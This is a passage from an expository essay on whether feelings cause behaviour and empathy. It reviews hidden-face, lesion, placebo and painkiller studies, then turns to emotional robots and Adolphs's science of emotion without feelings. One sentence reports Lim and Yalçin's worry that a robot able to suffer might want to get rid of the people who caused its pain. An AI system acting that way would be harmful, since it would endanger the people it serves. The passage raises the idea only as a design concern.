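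The table gives the estimates for fairly thirsty participants, one standard deviation above the average.

| Hidden faces | Poured | Drunk | Mood rating (−5 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angry | 37 ml | 12 ml | 2.34 |
| Neutral | 58 ml | 29 ml | 2.02 |
| Happy | 79 ml | 46 ml | 1.70 |

Thirsty people poured more than twice as much of the drink after happy faces as after angry ones, and drank nearly four times as much. Their moods did not differ reliably, and if anything, people who had seen happy faces reported feeling slightly worse. The faces had no reliable effect on people who were not thirsty, so the reaction seems to have made the drink more or less attractive to people who already wanted one.

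In a second study, 29 people took a single sip and said how much they would pay for a can. Thirsty people who answered straight after being shown the faces offered 38 cents after happy faces and 10 cents after angry ones. A questionnaire with twenty words for moods, such as "scared" and "irritable", again showed no difference in how they felt. But the effect on price disappeared among people who filled in that questionnaire first, which suggests that the reaction was real but very brief.

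In an earlier experiment by Winkielman, Robert Zajonc and Schwarz, hidden faces affected how much people liked unfamiliar drawings. Unlike the effect in the weather study, this one persisted when the experimenters gave people another explanation for any change in mood. If people had been basing their judgments on a feeling, that explanation should have reduced the effect. Apparently the participants had no such feeling, or did not use it.

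So an emotion state can probably steer action without a feeling that the person can report. This counts against the view that emotions affect behaviour only by being felt, though Adolphs did not claim that. But an unfelt state's effect on behaviour towards one glass of lemonade does not show that feelings have no effect when people do have them. The hidden faces produced only a crude positive or negative reaction. Working out that one is jealous, and deciding to leave the party before saying something unforgivable, may well require a feeling.

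The experiment also calls for caution because it was small. Its 39 participants were divided among three kinds of hidden face, so each group had about 13 people, hardly more than in the mood studies that failed to replicate. The effect did not appear in a second round of trials, when the experimenters reversed the expressions; they thought participants might have got used to the faces. A sample this small could also miss a slight change in mood, so the lack of a difference in mood ratings is weak evidence that participants felt nothing. But the ratings leaned in the opposite direction from what pleasure would predict, which makes it less likely that undetected pleasure caused the extra drinking.

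### People who cannot tell what they feel

If feelings help people regulate themselves, people who have trouble reading their feelings should also have trouble regulating themselves. In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Peter Sifneos coined the word *alexithymia* for patients who found it hard to identify and describe their emotions. It comes from Greek words meaning "no words for feelings". Psychologists now treat alexithymia as a trait that everyone has to some degree, and usually measure it with a questionnaire that asks, for example, whether people are often confused about which emotion they are feeling.

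In *Dealing with Feelings* (2009), Marte Swart, Rudie Kortekaas and André Aleman compared healthy people with high and low scores for alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's feelings. The high scorers reported suppressing the outward signs of emotion more often and using reappraisal, or changing how they think about a situation to change how they feel about it, less often. For example, a man who knows he is anxious about a medical test can remind himself that most results are harmless, but if he notices only the tightness in his stomach, he may mistake it for indigestion and take an antacid.

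This is what the monitoring function predicts, but it is not strong evidence. Alexithymia often occurs with depression and anxiety, which themselves affect regulation. Causation could also run the other way, since people who have spent years suppressing their emotions may have had little practice at naming them. The method also relies on people who have difficulty describing their inner lives to describe them accurately on a form.

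Alexithymia would also be an imperfect test even with ideal measurements. A person can feel dreadful without knowing whether he is angry, frightened or ashamed. If he then regulates himself badly, he lacks an understanding of the feeling, not the feeling itself. Such cases suggest that feelings contribute little to monitoring unless the person can recognise them. A clean test of Adolphs's premise would require people who have normal emotion states but no feelings, and people with alexithymia do not meet that condition.

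### The difficulty of changing only the feeling

Sad memories, insults and hidden faces change the brain, as drugs and electrodes do, and no known procedure changes a person's feeling without changing the underlying brain state. So when a saddened person behaves differently, the result doesn't show whether the brain state produced the feeling and the feeling produced the action, or the brain state produced both separately.

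Some researchers use mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect passes through another. *Ambiguity Processing Bias Induced by Depressed Mood Is Associated with Diminished Pleasantness* (2019) reports an experiment in which a sad mood made people find certain cues less pleasant. The less pleasant they found the cues, the more readily they interpreted an ambiguous cue as signalling punishment. The analysis indicated that part of the mood's effect on judgement passed through felt pleasantness, as feelings-as-information theory predicts.

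But a common cause could produce the same results. The same procedure saddens some people more than others, and their ratings of pleasantness reflect how strongly it affected them. If the brain state behind the rating also changes the judgement, the rating will predict the judgement even if the feeling has no effect on it. Similarly, a patient's temperature predicts how long he will stay in bed better than the fact that he has flu, even when the infection rather than the fever keeps him there.

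The weather and mood-freezing experiments seem to avoid the problem, because they leave the mood alone and change only what people believe about it. They give evidence that information about a person's own emotion state affects what she does, so her behaviour is not just a reflex that the state sets off. But a mere belief about one's emotion, like the one in Lewis's definition of fear, could carry this information. A sad participant may think "I am sad, and helping would cheer me up" because of how she feels, or her brain may have produced the belief and the feeling in parallel. The mood-freezing experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities, because the pill works on her beliefs in both cases.

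Evidence against feelings has a similar limit. Winkielman and his colleagues inferred from mood ratings that their participants had felt no change. Giving a rating is an action, so anyone who accepts it as evidence assumes that feelings, or at least the brain states that go with them, influence what people write. Participants might also have had a brief feeling that they didn't notice or forgot before rating their mood, though asking them immediately after they saw the faces made this less likely.

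The most useful comparison would be between two emotion states of the same kind and strength, only one of which the person feels. Comparing hidden faces with visible ones does not do this, because it tests awareness of the face, which is different from awareness of one's own reaction to it. In an experiment by Sheila Murphy and Zajonc, hidden expressions changed how people judged unfamiliar symbols, but clearly visible ones did not, perhaps because people who could see the face knew not to let it affect their judgement. A visible face also gives the brain much more to process than one shown for 16 milliseconds. If visible faces had produced the larger effect, the extra processing could have explained it as easily as any feeling.

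## Experiments on whether empathy depends on feeling

Adolphs also claimed that feelings have a second function, which is to let us understand other people's emotions. The word "empathy" covers at least three abilities, and his claim has different consequences for each. Suppose a man sees a colleague trap her finger in a car door. He may *recognise* that she is in pain. He may *share* the pain, wincing and feeling something unpleasant himself. He may also be *moved to help*, and go to look for ice. People can have one of these abilities without the others. A torturer can recognise pain very well without being moved to help. A newborn baby often cries when another baby cries, though it presumably has no idea what is wrong. An experienced paramedic may help at once without wincing.

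Adolphs described the empathy function mainly as recognising feelings in others. If he is right, people who cannot have a feeling, or whose feeling a drug has dulled, should be worse at detecting it in others. For sharing, part of the prediction is true by definition, because sharing a pain requires being in a state that resembles it. Whether the person must consciously feel that state is an open question. Adolphs's claim does not strictly require feelings to move us to help. But if they do, they have causal power over action, and dulling them should make people help less.

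### Simulation and the 108 patients

Adolphs's claim rests on the theory that we understand others by *simulation*. When the colleague's face twists, the man's brain produces the pattern of bodily signals that would occur if he made that face himself, and he identifies her emotion from that pattern. His own face doesn't have to move. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, who worked with Adolphs at the University of Iowa, proposed that the brain can generate the pattern internally, through what he called an "as-if loop".

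If this is right, people with damage to the somatosensory cortex, which registers touch and the condition of the body, should have trouble reading faces even if they see perfectly well. Adolphs, Damasio and colleagues (2000), in *A Role for Somatosensory Cortices in the Visual Recognition of Emotion*, tested 108 people with stable, clearly bounded brain damage. Each patient looked at 36 photographs of faces, six each for happiness, surprise, fear, anger, disgust and sadness, and rated every face for all six emotions, so that an angry face was also rated for fear and disgust. A patient's score was the correlation between these ratings and the average ratings of 18 healthy people. The researchers then compared the brain damage of the 54 patients with the lowest scores with that of the 54 with the highest.

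If damage at a given spot made no difference, about half the patients with damage there should have been in the lower-scoring group. The table gives the results for the six spots the researchers tested.

| Location of damage | Patients with damage there | Of these, in the lower-scoring half |
|---|---|---|
| Right primary somatosensory cortex | 14 | 13 |
| Right supramarginal gyrus, just behind it | 12 | 12 |
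| Right insula | 15 | 10 |
| Left frontal operculum | 9 | 7 |
| Right temporal pole | 11 | 3 |
| Left temporal pole | 10 | 5 |

Only the first two results were statistically significant after correction for the number of spots. Difficulty perceiving faces did not explain them, since the patients' ability to tell people's faces apart did not predict their scores. Difficulty finding words did not explain them either. In another task, 77 of the patients sorted photographs into piles by the similarity of the emotions, without having to name any, and damage to the right somatosensory areas again went with poor performance. Among 17 patients with damage in or next to the right somatosensory cortex, those who had lost more of their sense of touch also tended to rate the faces less normally. The information about touch came from old medical records, so this last result is only a rough check.

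Although the study was large, most of its patients had damage that extended beyond the somatosensory cortex, so some of their difficulty may have come from neighbouring areas. Other methods also support a role for the region. *Changes in Intrinsic Activity of the Primary Somatosensory Cortex* cites experiments in which magnetic stimulation over the right somatosensory cortex disrupted emotion recognition in people without such damage. Later studies of stroke patients are less consistent. *Structural integrity of the insula and emotional facial recognition performance following stroke* linked poor recognition mostly to damage around the *left* insula, but this analysis was exploratory and did not correct for the number of brain locations tested.

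Even if the somatosensory result is sound, it does not show that feelings help us recognise emotions. Adolphs and colleagues noted, five years before his chapter on robots, that "no conscious feeling need occur" during simulation. The patients had lost part of the brain's representation of the body, which they might have needed to read faces whether or not they felt it. *Somatosensory Representations Link the Perception of Emotional Expressions and Sensory Experience* (Kragel and LaBar, 2016), a brain-imaging study, comes a little closer to measuring feeling. Kragel and LaBar could tell from activity in the right somatosensory cortex which kind of emotion people were perceiving in a face or voice, and the activity also tracked the sensations those people reported. But this is a correlation, and the sensations may have accompanied recognition without contributing to it.

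### Couples in the scanner

Tania Singer and her colleagues studied sharing rather than recognition in *Empathy for pain involves the affective but not sensory components of pain* (2004). In an interview with the Cognitive Neuroscience Society, Singer says they invited couples to the laboratory and scanned the woman's brain while her partner sat next to the scanner. Sometimes the woman received a painful stimulus, and at other times a signal indicated that her partner was receiving one.

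The anterior insula and the front part of the anterior cingulate cortex responded in both cases. They responded more strongly in women who scored higher on questionnaires about empathy. The somatosensory cortex responded only when the woman herself was in pain. Singer and her colleagues concluded that we share the unpleasantness of another person's pain but not its sensory details. The study of the 108 patients used a different task, which may explain why its results seem to conflict with these. Those patients had to work out an emotion from a face, while the women learned from the signal that their partners were in pain.

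It is tempting to infer that the women felt something like their partners' pain. The difficulty is that the same region can be active for many reasons. Angelica Lim and Nilay Yalçin, in a survey of empathy in robots called *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (2026), mention that neuroscientists have linked the insula to heat, muscle ache, disgust, pleasant touch and parental love, as well as to pain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the anterior insula is active on 90 per cent of the occasions when a woman feels pain and on 60 per cent of the occasions when something else important happens to her. The odds that she is in pain, given that the region is active, are then

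> odds after the scan = odds before the scan × 0.9 / 0.6 = odds before the scan × 1.5.

If the chance was 50 per cent before the scan, it is only 60 per cent afterwards. A scanner also averages the activity of many neurons at each point, so one's own pain and another person's may involve different neurons in the same place. Zaki et al. (2007) add that people in pain may try to cope with it in ways they do not need when someone else is in pain, so the overlap may hide differences in what the brain is doing.

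Better evidence that people share pain comes from experiments that measure how seeing another person's pain changes what they feel. *The Role of Sensorimotor Processes in Pain Empathy* describes a study by Marco Loggia and colleagues in which people found painful heat more intense and more unpleasant after watching an actor undergo it, especially if they liked the actor. The empathy function requires an influence in the other direction, from one's own feeling to one's understanding of the other person. Researchers can look for that influence by making people less sensitive to pain.

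### Painkillers and empathy

In 2015, Markus Rütgen, Claus Lamm and their colleagues at the University of Vienna used placebos to test whether empathy depends on feeling. They convinced people that an inert pill was a strong painkiller, and for many people this belief reduced the pain of electric shocks. The participants also saw another person apparently receiving shocks. *Shared effects of the opioid antagonist naltrexone on first-hand and empathic pain* (Braunstein, Rütgen and Lamm, 2026) reports that the people whose own pain had decreased rated the other person's pain as milder and found it less unpleasant to watch. The team then gave some participants naltrexone, which blocks the receptors for the body's natural opioids. The drug largely undid the placebo's effects on both people's own pain and their empathy.

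This is stronger evidence than an overlap in a brain scan, because the researchers changed how much pain participants felt and empathy changed with it. But there are two possible reasons why participants rated the other person's pain as milder. They may have simulated the pain less vividly, or they may have reasoned that a shock that hardly hurt them could not be very bad for anyone else. In the second case, they used their own pain as evidence for a judgement and did not share the other person's pain. Naltrexone does not help to decide between these explanations, because restoring participants' own pain also restored the evidence. Reasoning in this way would have been a mistake, since the experimenters had told participants that the other person had taken no medicine.

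Dominik Mischkowski, Jennifer Crocker and Baldwin Way used a real painkiller, paracetamol, in two experiments published in 2016. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew who had taken it. Participants read about other people's injuries and humiliations, or imagined another participant hearing painfully loud blasts of noise. Those who had taken paracetamol rated the other person's pain and their own distress lower. They also found the noise less unpleasant when they heard it themselves, and this difference statistically accounted for the drug's effect on empathy.

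Paracetamol may dull emotional reactions in general, though. In a further experiment in 2019, Mischkowski and his colleagues asked people to read about happy events in other people's lives. Those on paracetamol took less pleasure in the stories, but they did not rate the characters as significantly less happy. The drug seems to have made people share the characters' happiness less while leaving their ability to recognise it more or less intact. This does not fit well with the idea that we recognise an emotion by having the feeling ourselves.

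### A drug trial that came out backwards

To remove the influence of people's beliefs about painkillers, Braunstein and colleagues gave 35 people naltrexone in one session and a placebo in another, at least a week apart. They told them that both pills were contrast agents to improve the brain scans. Each participant went through 60 trials, half with shocks to themselves and half with pretend shocks to an actor they had met beforehand. The shocks were either painful or barely noticeable. When the actor's shock was supposedly painful, the participant saw a photograph of the actor's face in pain.

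The researchers expected naltrexone to increase pain and empathy, because it blocks the body's own pain relief. Instead, participants on naltrexone rated their own shocks as less painful, by 0.43 standard deviations, and the actor's pain as less unpleasant to watch, by 0.36 standard deviations. Their ratings of how much pain the actor was in fell by 0.21 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. The drug did not reliably change how long they could hold a hand in cold water.

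Braunstein and her colleagues emphasise that participants' own pain and their discomfort at the actor's pain changed in the same direction, which suggests a shared mechanism. That inference is reasonable, but the study supports it only weakly. The main prediction was wrong. The result for unpleasantness had a p-value of 0.043, just under the usual limit of 0.05, but the researchers made three such comparisons. Correcting for this by dividing the limit by three gives about 0.017, which the result for participants' own pain just meets and the result for unpleasantness does not. The researchers argued that tests of separate hypotheses need no such correction. A scanner fault also made the brain images unusable, leaving only the ratings.

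Because ratings of the actor's pain hardly changed, they also argued that naltrexone affects the emotional side of empathy but not judgement. Falls of 0.36 and 0.21 are too similar to support this firmly in a sample of 35. But Braunstein and her colleagues cite studies of psilocybin, MDMA, alcohol and LSD that found the same pattern, in which people's emotional responses to others changed and their judgements of what others felt did not, with one exception for LSD. These tasks may be too easy to detect a loss of recognition, because participants who can see a face in pain may not need any simulation to say that the person is in pain.

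Braunstein and her colleagues acknowledge that all the placebo studies they rely on came from their own laboratory and that other laboratories have yet to replicate them. One of the Vienna team's own experiments also produced a negative result. In *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others’ Pain*, Hartmann, Riva and colleagues (2021) tested whether numbing the right hand with a placebo mainly reduced empathy for pain in a right hand, as it should if people copy the sensory details of another's pain. They found no sign that it did, which agrees with Singer's view that people share the unpleasantness of another's pain but not the sensation.

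### Whether less pain means less help

The most direct test of whether feelings affect action is whether people who feel less do less for others. *Placebo Analgesia Reduces Costly Prosocial Helping to Lower Another Person's Pain* (Hartmann, Forbes and colleagues, 2022) reports a preregistered study in which participants could reduce another person's pain through physical effort. Forty-five participants had pain relief from a placebo, and 45 had normal sensitivity to pain. The placebo group put less effort into helping. They also chose to help less often, though only at the lowest level of help on offer.

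People who found the other person's pain more unpleasant chose to help more often, and a mediation analysis indicated that this unpleasantness fully accounted for the placebo's effect. That is hard to reconcile with the study's finding that the two groups did not reliably differ in empathy, because the unpleasantness can explain the placebo's effect only if the placebo changed it. The placebo may have changed it by an amount too small to detect with 90 participants. There may also be another reason the placebo made people less willing to exert themselves, such as that they thought the shocks were not worth much trouble to prevent.

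Even if unpleasantness did drive the helping, this might not be a case of the empathy function. A woman who hates watching someone suffer may help to feel better herself, as the sad participants in the mood-freezing experiment apparently did. Her feeling would then influence her action mainly through the monitoring function. Repeating the Vienna study with some participants free to leave the room would help distinguish these motives. People who only want relief should leave, while people who care about the other person should stay and help.

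People may also help without sharing distress. In her interview, Singer contrasts empathy, which she associates with negative emotions, with compassion, which produces positive feelings. The paramedic who does not wince may still be concerned about her patient. Her concern would be a feeling that influences what she does, even though it differs from what the patient feels.

### People who have never felt pain

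People born with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare condition, feel little or no pain even from severe injuries. If we recognise other people's pain only by reproducing it in ourselves, people with the condition should be very bad at recognising it. Nicolas Danziger and his colleagues tested this in *Is pain the price of empathy?* (2006).

When the researchers described imaginary painful situations, the patients rated the pain much as other people did. They were also about as likely as other people to see pain in a face. But when they watched videos of painful accidents in which the victim showed no sign of pain in the face or voice, they gave significantly lower ratings than other people, their ratings varied more, and they were less upset. Patients with more emotional empathy in general rated other people's pain higher, but Danziger and his colleagues found no such relation in the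 comparison group.

The patients could evidently recognise pain in at least two ways without having felt it. They had learned from other people which injuries hurt, and they could read pained faces. Their difficulty with the silent videos suggests that when neither a description nor an expression is available, most of us rely on our own experience of pain. This fits the distinction between kidneys and dialysis machines, since feeling pain probably has the function of helping most people understand pain, but they could understand it without that feeling in many everyday situations.

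The result is limited evidence for either side. Danziger's patients had felt no pain since birth, so they had a lifetime to develop other methods, which other people may not use even if they could. The patients' poor ratings of the silent videos could come from a lack of memories of pain rather than a lack of feeling in the moment. Someone who has broken an arm knows how bad it is and may be able to judge another person's fracture without feeling anything at the time. Above all, the patients could presumably feel fear, grief and disgust, and may have understood pain partly by comparing it with those feelings. The study shows that people can empathise with pain they have never felt, but not that anyone could empathise without ever having felt anything.

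Three years later Danziger's team scanned the brains of such patients. *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, reports that the sight of another person's pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex in both the patients and the comparison group. Much the same regions responded to both kinds of pain in Singer's couples. The patients had no pain of their own to reproduce, so activity in these regions does not by itself show that someone shares another's pain. It may only reflect alarm at the sight of an injury.

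Patients who scored higher for empathy also showed more activity in midline brain regions that people use to take another's point of view. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, the team suggested that these patients were making up for the missing sensation by imagining the other person's emotions. Loggia, who was not involved, asked Science News how people can empathise with a dog that has hurt its tail, or how a man can understand menstrual pain. He suspected that they use the same regions as Danziger's patients. If so, everyone has some ability to understand feelings they have never had, and the patients only use it more.

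### Robots that copy, adjust and console

The robot Leonardo identifies a person's emotion by copying the expression with its own face, a step that the as-if loop can skip. If an engineer disconnected the part of the program that registers the position of Leonardo's face, the robot could no longer identify emotions, even though its cameras still worked. Adolphs and his colleagues found roughly the same thing in their patients. A machine without feelings could therefore produce the same result as the lesion study, which is another reason to doubt that the study supports a role for feelings.

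The robot could also learn from people's emotions. Lim and Yalçin describe how Breazeal's group taught Leonardo that a Big Bird toy was "good" and a Cookie Monster toy was "bad" by speaking about them in the tones that parents use with infants. Leonardo thus has the first ability, at least for clear expressions, and the second if sharing means having a matching emotion state, though it does not share any feeling. Hamilton explains that the matched states also direct Leonardo's attention and influence what it does next, so it would be a small step to add a rule that another's distress activates a goal of relieving it. Such a robot would help because it had detected someone's distress, but it might not be *moved* to help, if being moved means caring about the person.

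Damiano and Dumouchel (2020), in *Emotions in Relation*, think that comparing the robot's inner states with a person's is the wrong approach. They see emotion as part of *affective coordination*, the process by which people settle how they are disposed to act towards one another. Suppose two strangers sit down at the same table. One gives a guarded smile, the other relaxes slightly, the first leans forward, and after a minute both want to talk. Each person's attitude has partly determined the other's, mostly without either noticing. On this account, expression comes first and results in emotion, which is a moment that stands out in such an exchange, for example when the exchange suddenly reverses direction.

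Luisa Damiano and Paul Dumouchel accept that emotions then become relations, like being taller than someone, and that this goes against common sense. This view benefits robotics because a robot can take part in the exchange without having any feelings. It needs to adjust its expressions to a person's in a way that changes what the person, and preferably the robot too, is inclined to do. Damiano and Dumouchel think that some robots already do this to a limited extent, and that people's emotional relations with them are genuine.

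Damiano and Dumouchel's account is closer to behaviourism than anything in Kismet's design, because it defines emotion as a pattern of outward expression between agents rather than a state inside one of them. It also makes artificial empathy easier to achieve by changing what counts as empathy. A robot that coordinates well with a person may share an emotion in their sense, and may become more inclined to help, but it may not recognise what the person feels. Two dancers can adjust to each other perfectly while one has no idea that the other is grieving. The person interacting with the robot also has feelings, which may be a large part of why the exchange works. Damiano and Dumouchel do not show that two robots could have the same kind of relation.

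Lim and Yalçin's survey shows how much engineers have achieved without settling this dispute. Researchers usually distinguish affective empathy, an automatic matching of another's emotion, from cognitive empathy, which involves working out the other's point of view. Systems of both kinds focus on expressing emotion rather than feeling it, as do the language models that now produce sympathetic replies. People often respond well to them. In a controlled study of a virtual counsellor that encouraged healthier habits, participants strongly preferred an empathic animated character to a neutral one or to plain text. But expression has to suit the situation. People who played a game against a character named MAX found it odd when MAX cheered their victories, though a calming gesture from the character reduced their frustration.

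These systems can supply a good deal of recognition and some of the benefits of help. However, evidence that users like a character does not show that it has understood them, since a well-timed sympathetic face could please someone whose problem the program had completely misread. None of the systems has been shown to share a user's feelings. Lim and Yalçin cite a review that treats such sharing as a defining feature of human empathy, because the observer's feeling has to match the other person's.

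Lim tried to get closer to feeling with an "artificial insula", a central part of a robot's program that collects signals such as a low battery or an overheated motor and classes them as good or bad. In 2015 she and Hiroshi Okuno built a simple robot of this kind that learned to connect its bodily states with the expressions of human carers. Lim and Yalçin do not claim that this is enough for feeling. They ask what separates a robot with a low battery from a robot that feels bad about its low battery, and they doubt that a fixed list of bad states and matching reactions could make the difference. They also doubt that anyone should try to build a robot that really suffers with people, because it would have to be capable of pain and might want to get rid of whatever caused the pain, including the people who came to it for sympathy.

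## A science of emotion that sets feelings aside, 2016 to 2026

Nobody knows how to test whether a robot feels bad about its low battery or a mouse feels afraid of a hawk. Adolphs came to think that scientists could study the emotions of both without knowing whether they feel anything. In 2005 he had criticised Fellous and LeDoux for leaving conscious experience out of emotion, but by 2018 he was recommending that researchers leave it out, at least at first.

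### From robots to animals

The change went with an interest in animals. Adolphs and the biologist David Anderson published a framework for comparing emotions across species in 2014 and a book on the neuroscience of emotion in 2018. A scientist who defines fear as a feeling can learn little about it from mice, because the only measure of feelings that researchers agree on is what people say about them. The same definition makes it hard to study fear in infants or people who have lost their speech.

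Adolphs published *How should neuroscience study emotions?* online in 2016 as one side of a debate with the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. In it he separated several things that people call emotion. In his view, fear itself is a biological state with a function, distinct from feeling afraid, thinking about fear, seeing it in others and showing it in one's behaviour.

Adolphs (2026), in *Comparative neuroanatomy of emotion expression*, illustrates the differences between the concept of fear, the emotion state and the feeling with S.M., a patient who had lost the amygdala on both sides of her brain. She did not acquire conditioned fear, which Watson tried to produce in Albert, and she handled snakes and spiders. Yet she could describe fear well, including what causes it and how frightened people behave. Adolphs remarks that a large language model would have the same knowledge. S.M. had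 the concept of fear but apparently neither the emotion state nor the feeling.

S.M. lacked both the feeling of fear and the emotion state, and either loss could explain why she picked up snakes. Her case therefore doesn't show that the feeling of fear keeps other people away from them.

### The alien scientists

Adolphs and Andler imagine alien scientists who are skilled at research but have none of our ideas about the mind, including the idea of conscious experience. The aliens watch people and animals on earth and try to explain their behaviour. To explain a knee jerk, they need to refer only to the tap and the kick. To explain more complex behaviour, they have to suppose a change inside the animal, which they infer from its causes and effects. Statisticians call a quantity inferred in this way a latent variable. Adolphs and Andler think that one group of the aliens' latent variables would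 roughly match our emotions, though the aliens might not divide them into fear, anger and sadness.

The aliens would need these variables because many kinds of situation can lead to many kinds of response, a pattern that Adolphs and Andler call "fan-in, fan-out". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mouse treats ten kinds of event as dangerous and has eight ways of protecting itself. An account that ties every event directly to every response needs 10 × 8 = 80 links. If all ten events change a single inner state, and that state makes all eight responses more likely, 10 + 8 = 18 links are enough. Only the second account predicts that a drug that weakens the mouse's reaction to a hawk's shadow by acting on the shared state will also weaken its reaction to an alarm call.

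Neuroscientists have found circuits in mice that work roughly like this. In the superior colliculus, in the midbrain, activity builds up as a shadow grows overhead or as the alarm calls of other mice get louder. Adolphs explains that cells in a neighbouring region, the periaqueductal grey, respond once this signal passes a threshold, and the mouse then freezes or runs, depending on whether a hiding place is nearby. Recording this activity gives scientists the independent information about an inner condition that Skinner complained they rarely have.

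Adolphs and Andler say that the many-to-many pattern is why behaviourists failed to explain how stimuli lead to responses. This is a little unfair to Skinner, whose example of a man with a phobia of dead birds describes well how one stimulus produces many responses. He said less about why the man's responses all change together, which a shared inner state would explain.

Hunger and memory also involve latent variables, so the aliens would need some way to pick out the emotions. Adolphs and Andler offer a provisional list of features, such as being positive or negative, varying in intensity and lasting for a while. They also suggest that emotions are "semiflexible". Fear, for example, is more flexible than a reflex, which has one kind of cause and one kind of effect, but less flexible than planning a holiday, where a person can take anything into account. In their reply to critics, they borrow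 the economist and psychologist Herbert Simon's idea that emotions interrupt whatever an animal is doing. An antelope that sees a lion stops grazing at once, without careful thought, which would be too slow.

Adolphs and Andler also require an emotion to have the right history, which fits awkwardly with the story about aliens. They argue that an exact copy of a person, assembled by chance, would have no emotions at first, because a state's function depends on its history. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino objected in a published comment that the aliens identify emotions by what creatures can do now, and the copy can do everything the original can. Adolphs and Andler replied that without a history nobody can tell whether a state is working properly. That is a reason to care about history, but the copy would still run from a tiger as fast as the original, so whatever it lacks is not what makes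 people run.

### Setting feelings aside

Adolphs and Andler "bracket" feelings, which means leaving them out for now. They do not deny that feelings exist or matter, and they expect that a complete account will have to explain them. Scientists have no agreed theory of consciousness, so starting with feelings means starting with the hardest part. Feelings also don't distinguish emotions from other states, since pain and hunger are unpleasant and move us to act too.

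Adolphs and Andler also point out that researchers have learned a great deal about vision and memory without explaining what it is like to see or remember. In a later essay, *A Science of Emotion without Feelings*, Adolphs adds that colleagues usually accept this comparison but then go back to asking about conscious experience, which they never do with memory. They may have a good reason, because what fear is like seems more central to fear than what remembering is like is to memory. Adolphs and Andler mention this difference and reply, correctly, that it weakens the comparison but does not show that their method will fail.

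The choice of method affects what counts as an emotion. The awe a listener feels at music has no obvious use and may lack many of the features on the list. Adolphs and Andler are inclined to say that such a feeling may not indicate an emotion state at all. Someone who thinks awe at a symphony is as clear a case of emotion as any will say that this method does more than postpone the question of feelings.

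### What remains of the 2005 argument

Adolphs and Andler do not cite the chapter on robots, so they give no reason for departing from it. The table gives the chapter's argument as Hamilton reports it, adds the step he omits, and compares the full argument with what Adolphs has written since.

| Step in 2005 | Adolphs's later position |
|---|---|
| 1. Leaving experience out of an emotional robot commits its builder to behaviourism | He has dropped this. He leaves experience out himself, rejects behaviourism and thinks robots could have emotions |
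| 2. Strict behaviourism gives feelings no causal power over action | He no longer discusses this. He now faults behaviourists for lacking inner states |
| 3. Feelings let us monitor our own emotions and understand other people's | He no longer defends this |
| 4. Feelings could not do these things without affecting action | He does not discuss this, and has no need to once he stops defending step 3 |
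| 5. Feelings have causal power, and an account without them fails | He leaves the first half open. He has dropped the second half as a rule for starting research |

The change to step 3 matters most, because the case for the causal power of feelings rested on that step. In *What is An Emotion?* (Adolphs, Mlodinow and Barrett, 2019), a dialogue moderated by the physicist Leonard Mlodinow, Adolphs said that emotions have a function but that our conscious experience of them "has no clear function". He had just called its role unknown, so he probably meant that nobody has established a function, not that there is none. Even so, someone who holds this view cannot also use the monitoring and empathy functions as premises.

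Adolphs still holds that emotions are inner causes and that no list of acts can define them. In 2005 he argued from the variety of angry behaviour that we need feelings to tell which emotion is causing the behaviour. He now treats the same variety as an example of fan-out, and thinks that explaining it requires an inner state, whether or not that state is felt.

### One cause with two effects

Adolphs titled a 2019 chapter "Emotions are functional states that cause feelings and behavior". *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates* (2026) similarly defines emotions as temporary central states that bring about coordinated changes in experience, thought, behaviour and the body. On such a theory, the emotion state causes both the feeling and the behaviour. The feeling may then also influence the behaviour, or it may have no effect on it, as epiphenomenalists believe.

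A simple model shows why the aliens could not tell. Let E be the strength of a woman's fear state, F the strength of her feeling and B how fast she runs. Suppose that the state fixes the feeling, and that both may contribute to her running:

> F = cE
> B = aE + bF = (a + bc)E

The causal power of the feeling is b. If a = 3 and b = 0, the feeling has no effect and B = 3E. If a = 1, b = 2 and c = 1, the feeling causes most of B, but B is still 3E. The aliens measure the threat and the running, infer E, and find that B = 3E in both cases. Their science would succeed equally well either way, so its success would not be evidence that feelings have no effect.

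Skinner left inner states out of his laws. Adolphs puts them back but leaves feelings out of his explanation. Neither omission shows that what was left out has no effects.

The aliens might still detect the effects of feelings, if feelings have any. Suppose people calm themselves only when a second state registers the emotion. The aliens would then need another latent variable, which they might call a monitor, and they could map its causes and effects in detail. But they would have no reason to suspect that being in that state feels like anything.

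### The bold but anxious patient

LeDoux moved in the opposite direction. In 2005 he and Fellous were studying fear in terms of brain circuits and setting feelings aside, but he now holds that emotions are feelings. Adolphs describes his book with Anderson as in many ways a reaction to LeDoux's newer view. On that view, a mouse that freezes is using a *survival circuit*, which controls defence without requiring consciousness, and research on such circuits is not research on emotion. LeDoux holds that conscious fear requires a further step, in which the brain re-represents what is already in working memory, the small store of information a person is using at the moment.

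Some of this dispute is about a word, since both men think that unfelt processes can make an animal freeze. But it also affects medicine. The Transmitter's *Emotion research has a communication conundrum* (2025), a survey of the field with replies from 13 experts, explains the worry behind the stricter usage. The circuits that produce freezing lie below the cortex, while conscious fear may depend on circuits in the cortex. If so, scientists who call the lower circuits "fear circuits" may aim treatments for post-traumatic stress at the wrong part of the brain.

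LeDoux and the psychiatrist Daniel Pine used this distinction to argue against relying on animals to test drugs for anxiety. Suppose a drug makes timid rats explore open spaces, and a doctor gives it to a man who avoids parties because they make him anxious. He starts going to parties, but says he feels as anxious there as before. LeDoux and Pine would say that the drug changed his survival circuits but not his fear, and that no experiment on rats could have revealed this.

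Michael Fanselow and Zachary Pennington replied in 2018 that one central system produces the bodily, behavioural and felt parts of fear. If they are right, a drug that calms this system in a rat should also make a person feel less afraid, so the rat's behaviour is useful evidence. They also objected that the two-system view would reduce the study of fear to what people say about themselves. Their theory allows a drug to act on one part of fear separately, much as a drug that slows the heart may steady a violinist's hands while she still dreads the concert. The man at the party is therefore possible on either theory, and the dispute is about how often real drugs have such divided effects.

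An experiment by Kauvar and colleagues, described in The Transmitter, gives Fanselow and Pennington some support. The researchers recorded brain activity in mice and neurosurgical patients after a puff of air to the eye. In both species, a quick sensory signal spread through the brain, and a slower, more widespread pattern followed about 700 milliseconds later. The duration of the slower pattern tracked the discomfort people reported. This suggests that scientists can learn something about human discomfort from a mouse's brain, but the discomfort of an air puff is much simpler than dread of parties.

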